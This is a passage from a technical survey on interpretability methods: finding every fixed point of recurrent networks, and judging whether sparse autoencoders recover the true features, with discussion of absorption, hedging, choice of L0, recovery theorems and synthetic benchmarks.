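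A simpler memory, made of three unconnected units that each store one bit, has 27 fixed points: eight attractors, twelve saddles with one unstable direction, six with two and one with three. Their signs add up to $8 - 12 + 6 - 1 = 1$. Sussillo and Barak's list contains no points with two unstable directions, so these may be what is missing. They may not matter to Sussillo and Barak's account of how the network switches memories, which relies on the saddles with one unstable direction.

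A correct sum is weak evidence that a search has found every fixed point. Along a directional fiber, for example, the signs of successive fixed points alternate. If part of the fiber is a separate closed loop, the signs on that loop add up to zero, so a search that misses the whole loop still gets the right sum. The check also fails for networks with a continuous line of fixed points, because the determinant is zero there.

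### Proving that a fixed point is present or absent

A low value of $q$ does not prove that a fixed point exists, as the ghost showed. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem can supply a proof. It uses three numbers: the length $\eta$ of the first step that Newton's method would take from the reported point, the size $\beta$ of the inverse of $I - J$ there, and a bound $L$ on how quickly $J$ changes from place to place. If

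$$\beta L \eta \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

a true fixed point lies within $2\eta$ of the reported one.

Suppose a search on $x \mapsto \tanh(2x)$ stops at 0.96. Newton's first step has length 0.0025, $\beta$ is 1.20 and $L$ is 3.08, so the product of the three is about 0.009. A true fixed point therefore lies within 0.005 of 0.96. At the ghost in the network with $b = 0.55$, the derivative of $F$ is exactly 1, so $I - J$ has no inverse and the test cannot certify anything. It is correct that the ghost isn't certified, but this doesn't prove that there is no fixed point nearby.

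Interval arithmetic can prove that a range contains no fixed point. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, then rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the conclusion. The range from −0.720 to −0.712, for example, contains the ghost. Because $F$ increases with $x$, its lowest value on this range is $F(-0.720) \approx -0.7114$. Every state in the range therefore moves to a point above it, so none of them is fixed. Repeating the calculation on 125 ranges of the same width, which together cover −1 to 0, shows that the network has no fixed point in that interval.

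An interval version of Newton's method can also prove that a box contains exactly one fixed point. If a program divides the whole state space into boxes and shows that each contains either one fixed point or none, its list of fixed points is complete. When the program can't show either for a box, it splits the box and tries again.

The amount of computation required limits this method to small networks. In ten dimensions, a grid with 125 divisions per direction has about $10^{21}$ boxes. A program can use much larger boxes where the network moves quickly, but the number of boxes still tends to grow exponentially with the number of units. Connections between units also require smaller boxes, because uncertainty about every unit in a box adds to the uncertainty about each unit's next state.

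### Listing every fixed point of a piecewise-linear network

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) allow a different kind of proof. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is below a threshold, and above the threshold its output rises linearly with the input. Once a researcher fixes which units are above their thresholds, the network's update is linear, and the researcher can find its fixed point by solving one set of linear equations. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if it has the pattern of active units that the researcher assumed. Otherwise it is a virtual fixed point, which lies outside the region where those equations hold.

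Two units that inhibit each other show how this works:

$$z_1 \mapsto 0.5z_1 - \max(z_2, 0) + 1, \qquad z_2 \mapsto 0.5z_2 - \max(z_1, 0) + 1.$$

There are four patterns. If both units are active, the solution is (⅔, ⅔). If only the first is active, it is (2, −2), and if only the second is, it is (−2, 2). Each of these three solutions fits the pattern assumed. If neither unit is active, the equations give (2, 2), which contradicts the assumption. The network therefore has exactly three fixed points. This calculation requires no choice of tolerance, and it can't count a slow point as a fixed one.

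With $N$ units, however, there are up to $2^N$ patterns: about a thousand for 10 units and about $10^{18}$ for 60. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, devised a shortcut called SCYFI, which searches for both fixed points and repeating cycles. For fixed points it works as follows:

1. Choose a pattern of active units at random and solve its equations.
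2. If the solution fits the pattern and is new, add it to the list.
3. If not, take the pattern that the solution actually has, and solve again with that one.
4. After a set number of attempts without a discovery, start again from a new random pattern. Stop after a set number of restarts without a discovery.

In the two-unit example, a run that starts with neither unit active gets (2, 2), switches to the pattern with both units active, and finds the real fixed point at (⅔, ⅔).

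Eisenmann and colleagues tested how SCYFI scales by building networks around a known fixed point and counting how many patterns it tried before finding that point. In networks whose weights resembled those of trained ones, the count grew roughly with the square of the number of units, far more slowly than it would in an exhaustive search. The test measured the time needed to find one chosen fixed point, which is only weak evidence of how long it takes to find them all.

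SCYFI's guarantees are much weaker than its average performance. Eisenmann and colleagues show that it will almost surely find everything if it restarts often enough to try every pattern. The formula at the beginning of this section gives the number of restarts needed, with $p = 1/2^N$. For 20 units, SCYFI needs about three million restarts to have a 95% chance of starting from one particular pattern.

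SCYFI also provably finishes in at most linear time under certain conditions. One is that the weights are so small that any two states move closer together at every step. Such a network has only one fixed point, so a search that finds it has missed nothing. More than 95% of the 361 trained networks in the same study had matrix norms between 1 and 3, which are too large to meet this condition.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* gives an exact method for networks whose weight matrix has low rank, meaning that the units influence one another through only a few combined signals. If the rank is $R$, every fixed point lies in an $R$-dimensional slice of the state space. Each unit's threshold cuts this slice in two, and $N$ cuts can divide it into at most

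$$\sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{N}{r}$$

regions. For a fixed rank, this number grows in proportion to $N^R$ instead of $2^N$. A network with 60 units and rank 2 has at most 1,831 regions to check.

To find the regions, the method takes every group of $R$ units and computes the point in the slice where all of them are at their thresholds. Switching each of those units on or off gives the patterns of the regions that meet at that point. The program then solves $R$ equations for each distinct pattern and keeps the solutions that fit. For 60 units and rank 2, it solves about 3,600 pairs of equations to produce the complete list.

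The previous section's 17 fixed points come from a network of exactly this size, trained to remember one of eight angles. The researchers ran SCYFI, the search that usually missed some of them, 20 times with the same number of matrix inversions as the exact method. In a second network, with 128 units and also 17 fixed points, SCYFI did not find them all within the time allowed. The paper suggests that random starting patterns tend to lead to the same few regions, so restarts mostly rediscover the same fixed points. Restricting SCYFI's starts to patterns that occur in the slice improved its results.

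The exact method takes much more computation as the rank grows. A ReLU network with 512 units has up to 22 million regions at rank 3 and nearly 300 billion at rank 5. The guarantee also requires the rank to be exactly low. If a researcher approximates an ordinary trained network by a low-rank one, the method finds all the fixed points of the approximation, but the original network may have different ones.

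### What carries over to dictionaries and circuits

The statistical estimates can also be applied to sparse autoencoders, but they are weaker there because they can depend heavily on the rule for matching latents. A researcher could train two sparse autoencoders with different seeds, match their latents, and apply capture–recapture. If each has 1,000 latents and 500 match, the estimated total is 2,000. If a looser similarity threshold raises the number of matches to 800, the estimate falls to 1,250. The matching rule rarely makes so much difference with fixed points.

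A researcher can test each fixed point before counting it, but has no equally direct test for a latent or an edge, so the estimated total covers everything the search tends to return, including false discoveries. If noise adds a few different edges to a circuit on every run, the Good–Turing estimate rises even though the noise adds no real structure.

Shared blind spots are also harder to avoid. If an objective merges two properties that always occur together in the training text, every run on that text will merge them, and comparing the runs will not reveal the miss. Non-uniqueness causes a different error. If each run keeps one of two interchangeable components at random, capture–recapture counts every circuit as incomplete, even though each has all the components it needs.

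The index check has no useful equivalent for neural networks, because no theorem fixes the number of features in a network or edges in a circuit. A Newton–Kantorovich test could in principle show that a trained dictionary lies close to an exact stationary point of its objective, but that point may still be the wrong dictionary. Using interval arithmetic to rule out all the alternatives is infeasible for a dictionary with millions of parameters.

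Exhaustive enumeration works for circuits in very small networks, such as those Méloux and colleagues trained. In a network the size of GPT-2 Small, proofs are limited to narrower claims about how a given circuit behaves.

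## Fitting a feature dictionary, and why the best-scoring one can be wrong

Researchers judge a feature dictionary mainly by its training score, because its entries, unlike fixed points, don't have to satisfy an equation that can be checked. In several common situations, the true features score worse than a wrong set.

The search assumes that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", for which a language model might add together directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If these directions all had to be perpendicular, a 768-dimensional activation vector could represent only 768 features. In superposition, the directions are only nearly perpendicular, so far more of them fit. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) fits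 16,384 features into 768 dimensions for an artificial test set. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is only about 0.15, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

Measuring the strength of one feature also picks up a little of every other feature active at the time. This interference stays small if few features are active at once, so the search looks for sparse solutions.

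### From activations to latents and back

An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients $c$, and its decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$c = \sigma(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d c + b_d.$$

Each row of $W_e$ is a detector for one latent. The encoder takes the row's dot product with the activations, adds that latent's entry in $b_e$, and applies $\sigma$, which sets weak responses to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a dictionary direction, and $b_d$ is an offset that is the same for every input. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, while a separate mechanism limits L0, the average number of latents active at once.

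In the original version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and the loss includes the L1 penalty $\alpha\|c\|_1$. The dictionary directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. The penalty also shrinks every coefficient. If a feature of strength 1 has its own latent, coding it with coefficient $c$ gives a loss of $(1-c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is lowest at $c = 1 - \alpha/2$.

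A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest $k \times b$ coefficients across a batch of $b$ inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, passes on any response above it unchanged, and penalizes the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, so training uses a smoothed version of it.

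The loss of a Matryoshka SAE sums the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and the full set. Each inner dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the later latents, which pushes general features towards the earlier ones.

Users of any version also have to set the dictionary's width, its L0, the training data and the length of training. The data matter because a feature that is rare in the training text may get no latent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in another, depending on the pair. Budget usually determines the length of training, and a run can end at a worse loss than the same dictionary could reach.

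### How training gets stuck

Suppose an SAE has one latent and has to reproduce the number 1 as the product of an encoder weight $w$ and a decoder weight $d$. The error $(1 - wd)^2$ is convex in $w$ if $d$ is fixed, and convex in $d$ if $w$ is fixed, but not jointly convex in both. The pairs (2, ½) and (½, 2) have zero error, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), has an error of 0.32.

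This does no harm with one feature, since any downhill path from positive weights leads to a perfect solution. With two features, training can get stuck. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features that appear one at a time, and two latents, of which only the stronger may fire. One latent responds equally to both features, and its dictionary direction is their average, (½, ½). The other never fires. The total squared error is 1, although a latent for each feature would bring it to zero. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. Nor can a small change to both, because the silent latent is too weak to replace the active one.

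Tang and colleagues call a point a partial minimum if changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't improve it. They prove that every grouping that puts at least two features in the same latent has a partial minimum with positive error, provided that an encoder can produce that grouping. Ten perpendicular features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and only one gives each feature its own latent.

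Some of these points may not trap the optimizer, because changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the error. In the two-feature example, such a joint change does lower the error if both latents can fire at once. The proof also uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single active feature. If at most $m$ features are active on average, the approximation can be off by up to $m^2$ times the largest error on any input, so the guarantee is useful only when $m$ is well below 1.

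Dead latents, which never fire, are better evidence that real training gets stuck. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so small changes to its weights don't affect the error and training doesn't move them. One remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead latents to produce a separate reconstruction. Another, resampling, restarts dead latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps, and the run with resampling after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss. Both runs had the same objective, so the higher loss without resampling was a search failure. The lower loss doesn't show that the resampled dictionary was closer to the true features.

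Even a loss of zero wouldn't show that. Take two perpendicular features with strengths $h_1$ and $h_2$, neither of them negative, and three latents:

- one with coefficient $h_1 + h_2$ and direction (½, ½)
- one with coefficient $\max(h_1 - h_2, 0)$ and direction (½, −½)
- one with coefficient $\max(h_2 - h_1, 0)$ and direction (−½, ½)

The wrong dictionary's directions reconstruct every input exactly, but each is 45° or more away from both features. Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't determine a unique dictionary, and only the sparsity constraint can rule out the wrong one. Suppose both features have strength 1 whenever they appear. The wrong dictionary then uses two latents when a feature appears alone and one when both appear together, while the correct dictionary uses one and two. The wrong dictionary is therefore sparser on average whenever the features appear together more often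 than alone.

### Feature absorption

Many features of language imply other features. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that a sparsity penalty distorts such pairs even when the training data contain enough information to tell the two features apart.

Suppose a parent feature $f_1$ and a child feature $f_2$ are perpendicular and have strength 1, and the child appears only with the parent. The true dictionary has a latent for each, and both latents fire when both features are present. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's direction is unchanged but the child's becomes $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This latent alone reconstructs the pair, so the L1 penalty for the pair falls from 2 to about 1.41, as it did for the two properties that always occur together. The encoder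 uses $f_1 - f_2$ as the parent's detector, so the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the absorbed one's lower penalty gives it the lower loss.

This is an objective failure. If a fraction $\delta$ of the parent moves into the child's direction, the cost when both are present is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

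which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. An optimizer that started at the true dictionary would move away from it. Penalizing the number of active latents makes the incentive stronger, since that cost falls from 2 to 1.

In one of their experiments with artificial data, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The trained SAE absorbed the parent as expected, so the parent's latent did not fire on a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent. When the same features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. In another run, the parent's strength varied a little, and its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1.

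The same thing happens in language models. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. But it fires about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

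They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. They point out that absorption makes latents unreliable for detecting behaviour such as deception. A monitor that relied only on a general "deception" latent could miss any type of deception that had its own latent.

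A strong enough penalty can also remove the children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers $k$ related features that are active together, such as types of fruit, each differing from a shared family direction by an amount $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, replacing all $k$ latents with one saves $\lambda(k-1)$ and adds $k\alpha^2$ to the error. The single latent is therefore cheaper if

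$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Zhang reports that in SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, the gaps between parent and child directions follow the predicted order across families of words. For families not used to choose the measure, the partial correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. This supports the predicted order but doesn't test the exact threshold.

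### Feature hedging

A dictionary with too few latents would ideally represent some features correctly and leave out the rest. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that minimizing reconstruction error is enough to make it mix parts of the missing features into the ones it represents.

In one of the paper's examples, an SAE has a single latent, and a parent feature appears alone in 30% of inputs and with its child in 10%. A latent that matches the parent exactly has an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17° towards the child lowers the error to 0.07, because it reconstructs the pair better and the parent alone only slightly worse. A sparsity penalty can't prevent this, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way. If two features tend not to occur together, the lowest-error latent for one contains a negative amount of the other.

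To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the original and the extended version. If an old latent had been partly representing a feature that had no latent of its own, it should shift once that feature gets one. They measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new latents, minus their movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still found some at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

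Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. The Matryoshka design has the same trade-off. Its inner dictionaries reduce absorption because they have to work on their own, but they increase hedging because they are narrow.

### The wrong L0

Many papers treat L0 as a free choice between simpler descriptions and better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the data determine a correct L0, and that setting it lower corrupts the dictionary.

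Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial data with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. An SAE that can't use enough latents can lower its error by combining several correlated features in each one. They also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. In a smaller experiment, they started training at the true dictionary with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, and the latents still became mixtures of features.

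Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but all were affected at 5. The starting value also mattered, since a run that lowered L0 from 20 to 11 found the true features, while one that raised it from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. The low L0 had caused an objective failure. Raising it fixed the objective but left a search failure, apparently because the optimizer was stuck in a local minimum it had reached at the low setting.

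In a language model nobody knows the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest an indirect check. Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions should rise when L0 is wrong. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

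The check is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the right one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single L0 that is right for every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. In the absorption study, latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and results varied by letter.

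### When recovery is provable

Several theorems give conditions under which an SAE finds the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true dictionary is the unique best solution in the limit where features become extremely rare. The proof assumes that features occur independently, that no two point in similar directions, and that the SAE has exactly one latent per feature, an encoder and decoder that share weights, and no L1 penalty.

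The limit matters because features that are active together can hide each other. In one example from the paper, two features point in opposite directions, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so even an SAE with the correct dictionary outputs strengths of 0.2 and 0. A single feature with strength 0.2 would produce identical activations, so no other method could do better from that input alone. The theorem's limit avoids such cases by making it almost certain that at most one feature is active at a time. In a model with a million features, each would have to be active on far fewer than one token in a million.

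Cui and colleagues describe the best solution but don't show whether training reaches it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a particular training algorithm recovers every feature if the data come from their model of activations and meet further conditions. That model treats each activation vector as a combination of a few features with non-negative strengths. The algorithm replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that raises or lowers each latent's bias during training, to keep the latent from firing too often or not at all. The proof addresses search failure, which the other theorems leave open, but only in a simplified setting. For language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues use a modified version of the algorithm that sorts latents into groups.

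*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead compares two trained SAEs. If both reconstruct the activations with little error, and other conditions hold, their dictionaries must be nearly the same. One condition is that the coefficients are the best fit for the active latents. An L1 penalty violates this condition because it shrinks the coefficients.

The theory by Peng and colleagues is the most relevant to real SAEs, because it covers dictionaries with far fewer latents than there are features. It assumes that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most $K$ features, and that the SAE uses the correct $K$. If training also gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common.

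This guarantees very little. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of the number of latents, $m$. For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations and suspect a stronger theorem is possible.

They also prove a version for parent and child features, which seems to contradict the work on absorption but rests on different assumptions. Their SAE gains nothing by using fewer than $K$ latents. They also let a child be stronger than its parent, so full absorption would sometimes require the parent's latent to have a negative coefficient, which an SAE doesn't allow. The theorem guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, though their directions may differ from the true ones.

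The theory predicts that parent features lost in medium-sized dictionaries will return in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. In a dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for texts starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the figure fell to 24%, because a separate latent represented "ab" instead. With 131,072 latents, it was back to 95%. The larger dictionaries also had a higher L0, and when the smaller ones were given the same L0, the dip disappeared. This suggests that too low an L0 had caused the loss, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect.

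About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. The theory predicts this stability, but a flaw in the objective could also produce it.

### How well language models fit the assumptions

A computer has checked the proofs by Peng and colleagues, so the open question is whether language models meet their conditions. Extreme sparsity is the least plausible condition. If the correct L0 is anywhere near 200, each activation contains roughly that many features, and neither the theorem by Cui and colleagues nor the approximate loss used by Tang and colleagues applies. Independence is also unrealistic, because words and concepts form hierarchies and some topics rarely occur together. Both conditions matter in practice, since absorption and hedging appear when features are related.

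Real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than there are features, so theorems that require a latent for each feature don't apply to them. The theory by Peng and colleagues avoids this condition but requires the correct $K$, which users can estimate only roughly. It also requires training to come close to the lowest possible error, and nobody can check that for a large SAE.

Researchers also disagree about whether all features are single directions. Some have found features arranged in circles, such as dates, but Peng and colleagues argue that these circles can arise from combinations of ordinary features. Settling that question wouldn't be enough to make SAEs reliable. In *SynthSAEBench*, every feature is a single direction by construction, yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no SAE design that recovered the features perfectly.

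Peng and colleagues have tested their predictions only on embedding models. They name the residual stream, which carries information between a language model's layers, as a natural next test. The SAE that missed "short" was trained on residual stream activations.

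## Measuring recovery when the true features are known

Researchers count the features an SAE misses by making artificial activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and gave each one a probability of firing. They made each activation vector by randomly picking which features fired (about 20 on average), giving each of these a strength close to 1, and adding up the results. They trained SAEs on only these vectors, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the true number of features and the average number that fired. Then they compared the learned dictionaries with the original directions.

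### Scoring a match

For each true feature, Korznikov and colleagues find the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. They count the feature as recovered if the similarity exceeds 0.8 (an angle of less than 37°). By chance alone, a random direction in 100 dimensions has a similarity of roughly 0.35 with the nearest of 3,200 others.

This score lets one latent count for several features. Suppose two features are perpendicular, one latent lies halfway between them, and a second latent is perpendicular to both. The first latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each feature, so the average best similarity is 0.71, even though the second latent is useless.

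The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing latents with features one to one. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and $w_j$ and $d_i$ are their directions, all of length 1. In the example, the halfway latent can count for only one feature and the other feature gets a similarity of zero, so the MCC is 0.35.

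Neither score checks whether a latent fires at the right time. For that, researchers treat the latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Firing without the feature lowers its precision $P$, and staying silent when the feature is present lowers its recall $R$. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If absorption keeps a parent latent from activating on a fifth of the parent's appearances, its F1 is only 0.89, even if it points in exactly the right direction and so has a perfect similarity.

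### Good reconstruction with few of the features

In the first of Korznikov and colleagues' two experiments, every feature fired equally often, in 0.625% of samples. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, but a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

In the second experiment, feature frequencies followed a long-tailed distribution, as they seem to in language models. The most common features fired in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

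The feature frequencies help explain why the reconstruction is so good. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that finds only those can reconstruct much of the data. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK's dictionary may therefore describe a typical activation very well, but it would be poorly suited to finding features that the network seldom uses.

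### Why the features went missing

One possible excuse for the SAEs is that the problem had no solution. With too many features active in too few dimensions, different combinations can produce the same activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use a standard result about this limit. If $k$ of $N$ features are active at once, and their directions are known and suitably random, the number of dimensions needed to work out which ones are active is about

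$$k \ln(N/k),$$

up to a constant factor. For 20 active features out of 3,200, this comes to 102 dimensions, and Korznikov and colleagues used 100. Their test is close to the limit.

TopK's near-perfect result on the equal-frequency data shows that an SAE could learn the directions, so the other designs must have failed because of their objective or their search. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's rigid limit of 20 latents per input allows fewer alternative solutions. This is a little surprising, because the true number of active features varied from sample to sample, and BatchTopK can adapt to that while TopK can't. Scoring the true dictionary on BatchTopK's objective would show whether the objective or the search caused BatchTopK's failure.

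Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated two other possible causes, a bad dictionary and a bad encoder. On artificial data, they used a solver that works out the active features afresh for each input. With the true dictionary, it recovered those features almost perfectly at every size tested. It still fell short when they gave it a dictionary learned by an SAE, because the SAE's directions were substantially wrong. A better encoder could not have fixed that. An older method, which alternates between solving for the coefficients and updating the dictionary, learned better directions in small problems but also failed when the number of features grew large.

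Rare features are also learned more slowly. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that a latent's direction improves only on inputs where its feature appears. If the most common feature appears N times as often as the rarest, and the pattern of activity is held fixed, plain gradient descent needs at least N times as long to learn the rarest feature. In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, N is about 20,000. Adam, the optimizer that many SAEs use, reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the missing features may therefore be search failures that longer training would correct.

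### A larger and more realistic test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to include the relationships between features that cause absorption and hedging. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at once. By the formula above, this needs about 210 dimensions, well below the 768 available.

A program decides which features fire by drawing correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and comparing each number with a threshold that gives the feature its intended frequency. These frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of samples. The features include 10,880 that belong to 128 family trees. Each tree extends three levels below its root, and each parent has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of a parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The child's strength also rises and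 falls with the parent's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each, using five seeds per setting. These are their average scores at an L0 of 25:

| Design | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Original, with L1 penalty | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
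| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction but the worst F1, so a researcher who chose among these dictionaries by explained variance would pick the one whose latents are the least reliable detectors. The design with the best F1 and MCC is second to last on reconstruction. Worse reconstruction doesn't always come with better detection, though, since the original design does badly on almost every measure.

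L0 matters about as much as the choice of design. Lowering it from 25 to 20 raises JumpReLU's F1 from 0.732 to 0.824 but slightly lowers Matryoshka's. In general, a higher L0 improves recall and worsens precision, because latents fire more often both when they should and when they shouldn't.

No SAE in the study exceeded an F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Almost all the information needed to detect these features can therefore be extracted from the activations with a linear readout. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, which nobody can provide for the unknown features of a language model.

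### Reading a score from a dictionary that is too small

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width to imitate the shortage of latents in real dictionaries.

MCC and F1 do not reflect this shortfall. MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller (here 4,096), and F1 is an average over latents, so a dictionary could score a perfect 1 on both and still miss 12,288 features. A Matryoshka MCC of 0.79 measures the quality of the latents, which is closer to precision than to recall, and does not mean that the SAE found 79% of the features. The shortfall is smaller if each feature is weighted by how often it fires, because the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 active in an average sample.

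The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An MCC of 0.79 could mean that every latent is about 38° away from its feature. It could also mean that about three-quarters of the latents match exactly and the rest are no better than random directions, which have a similarity of about 0.15 with their nearest feature. An auditor could trust most individual latents in the second case but none in the first.

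A score below 1 at this width doesn't prove that the optimizer got stuck, because part of the shortfall can come from hedging, which is an objective failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that they want designers to solve this problem. Researchers need a dictionary with 16,384 latents to test how an SAE performs when it has enough capacity.

Vafaii and colleagues ran that test with their own design, BeFOND, and several standard ones. BeFOND had the highest MCC and F1, including for the rarest quarter of the features. It rescales the dictionary updates so that rare features learn faster, and it replaces the encoder with repeated rounds of inference in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. The current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. The researchers switched off the rule that ties a child's strength to its parent's, so their scores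 aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and learns badly

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. It picks the latent most closely aligned with the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made $k$ choices. This should help with overlapping features, because the SAE removes the first feature's contribution before looking for the second.

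Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit and the other designs with the same number of features in 256 to 1,536 dimensions. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected for a harder problem, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

They attribute this to Matching Pursuit overfitting the overlap between features. In a crowded space, some latent will usually point roughly towards what remains of the vector, even if its feature is absent. Choosing that latent lowers the error, and training then adjusts the dictionary to make such choices more useful. About a sixth of the Matching Pursuit latents also had the same best-matching feature as another latent, compared with about 0.1% in the Matryoshka SAE.

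Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoding procedures may overfit easily, which could explain why simple encoders are hard to beat. But this explanation does not fit BeFOND, whose inference is also more flexible than a simple encoder. BeFOND had the highest MCC of the designs compared at every level of overlap, and its lead over SAEs with ordinary encoders grew as the overlap increased. Matching Pursuit's problem is probably the criterion it applies at each step, rather than its use of several steps.

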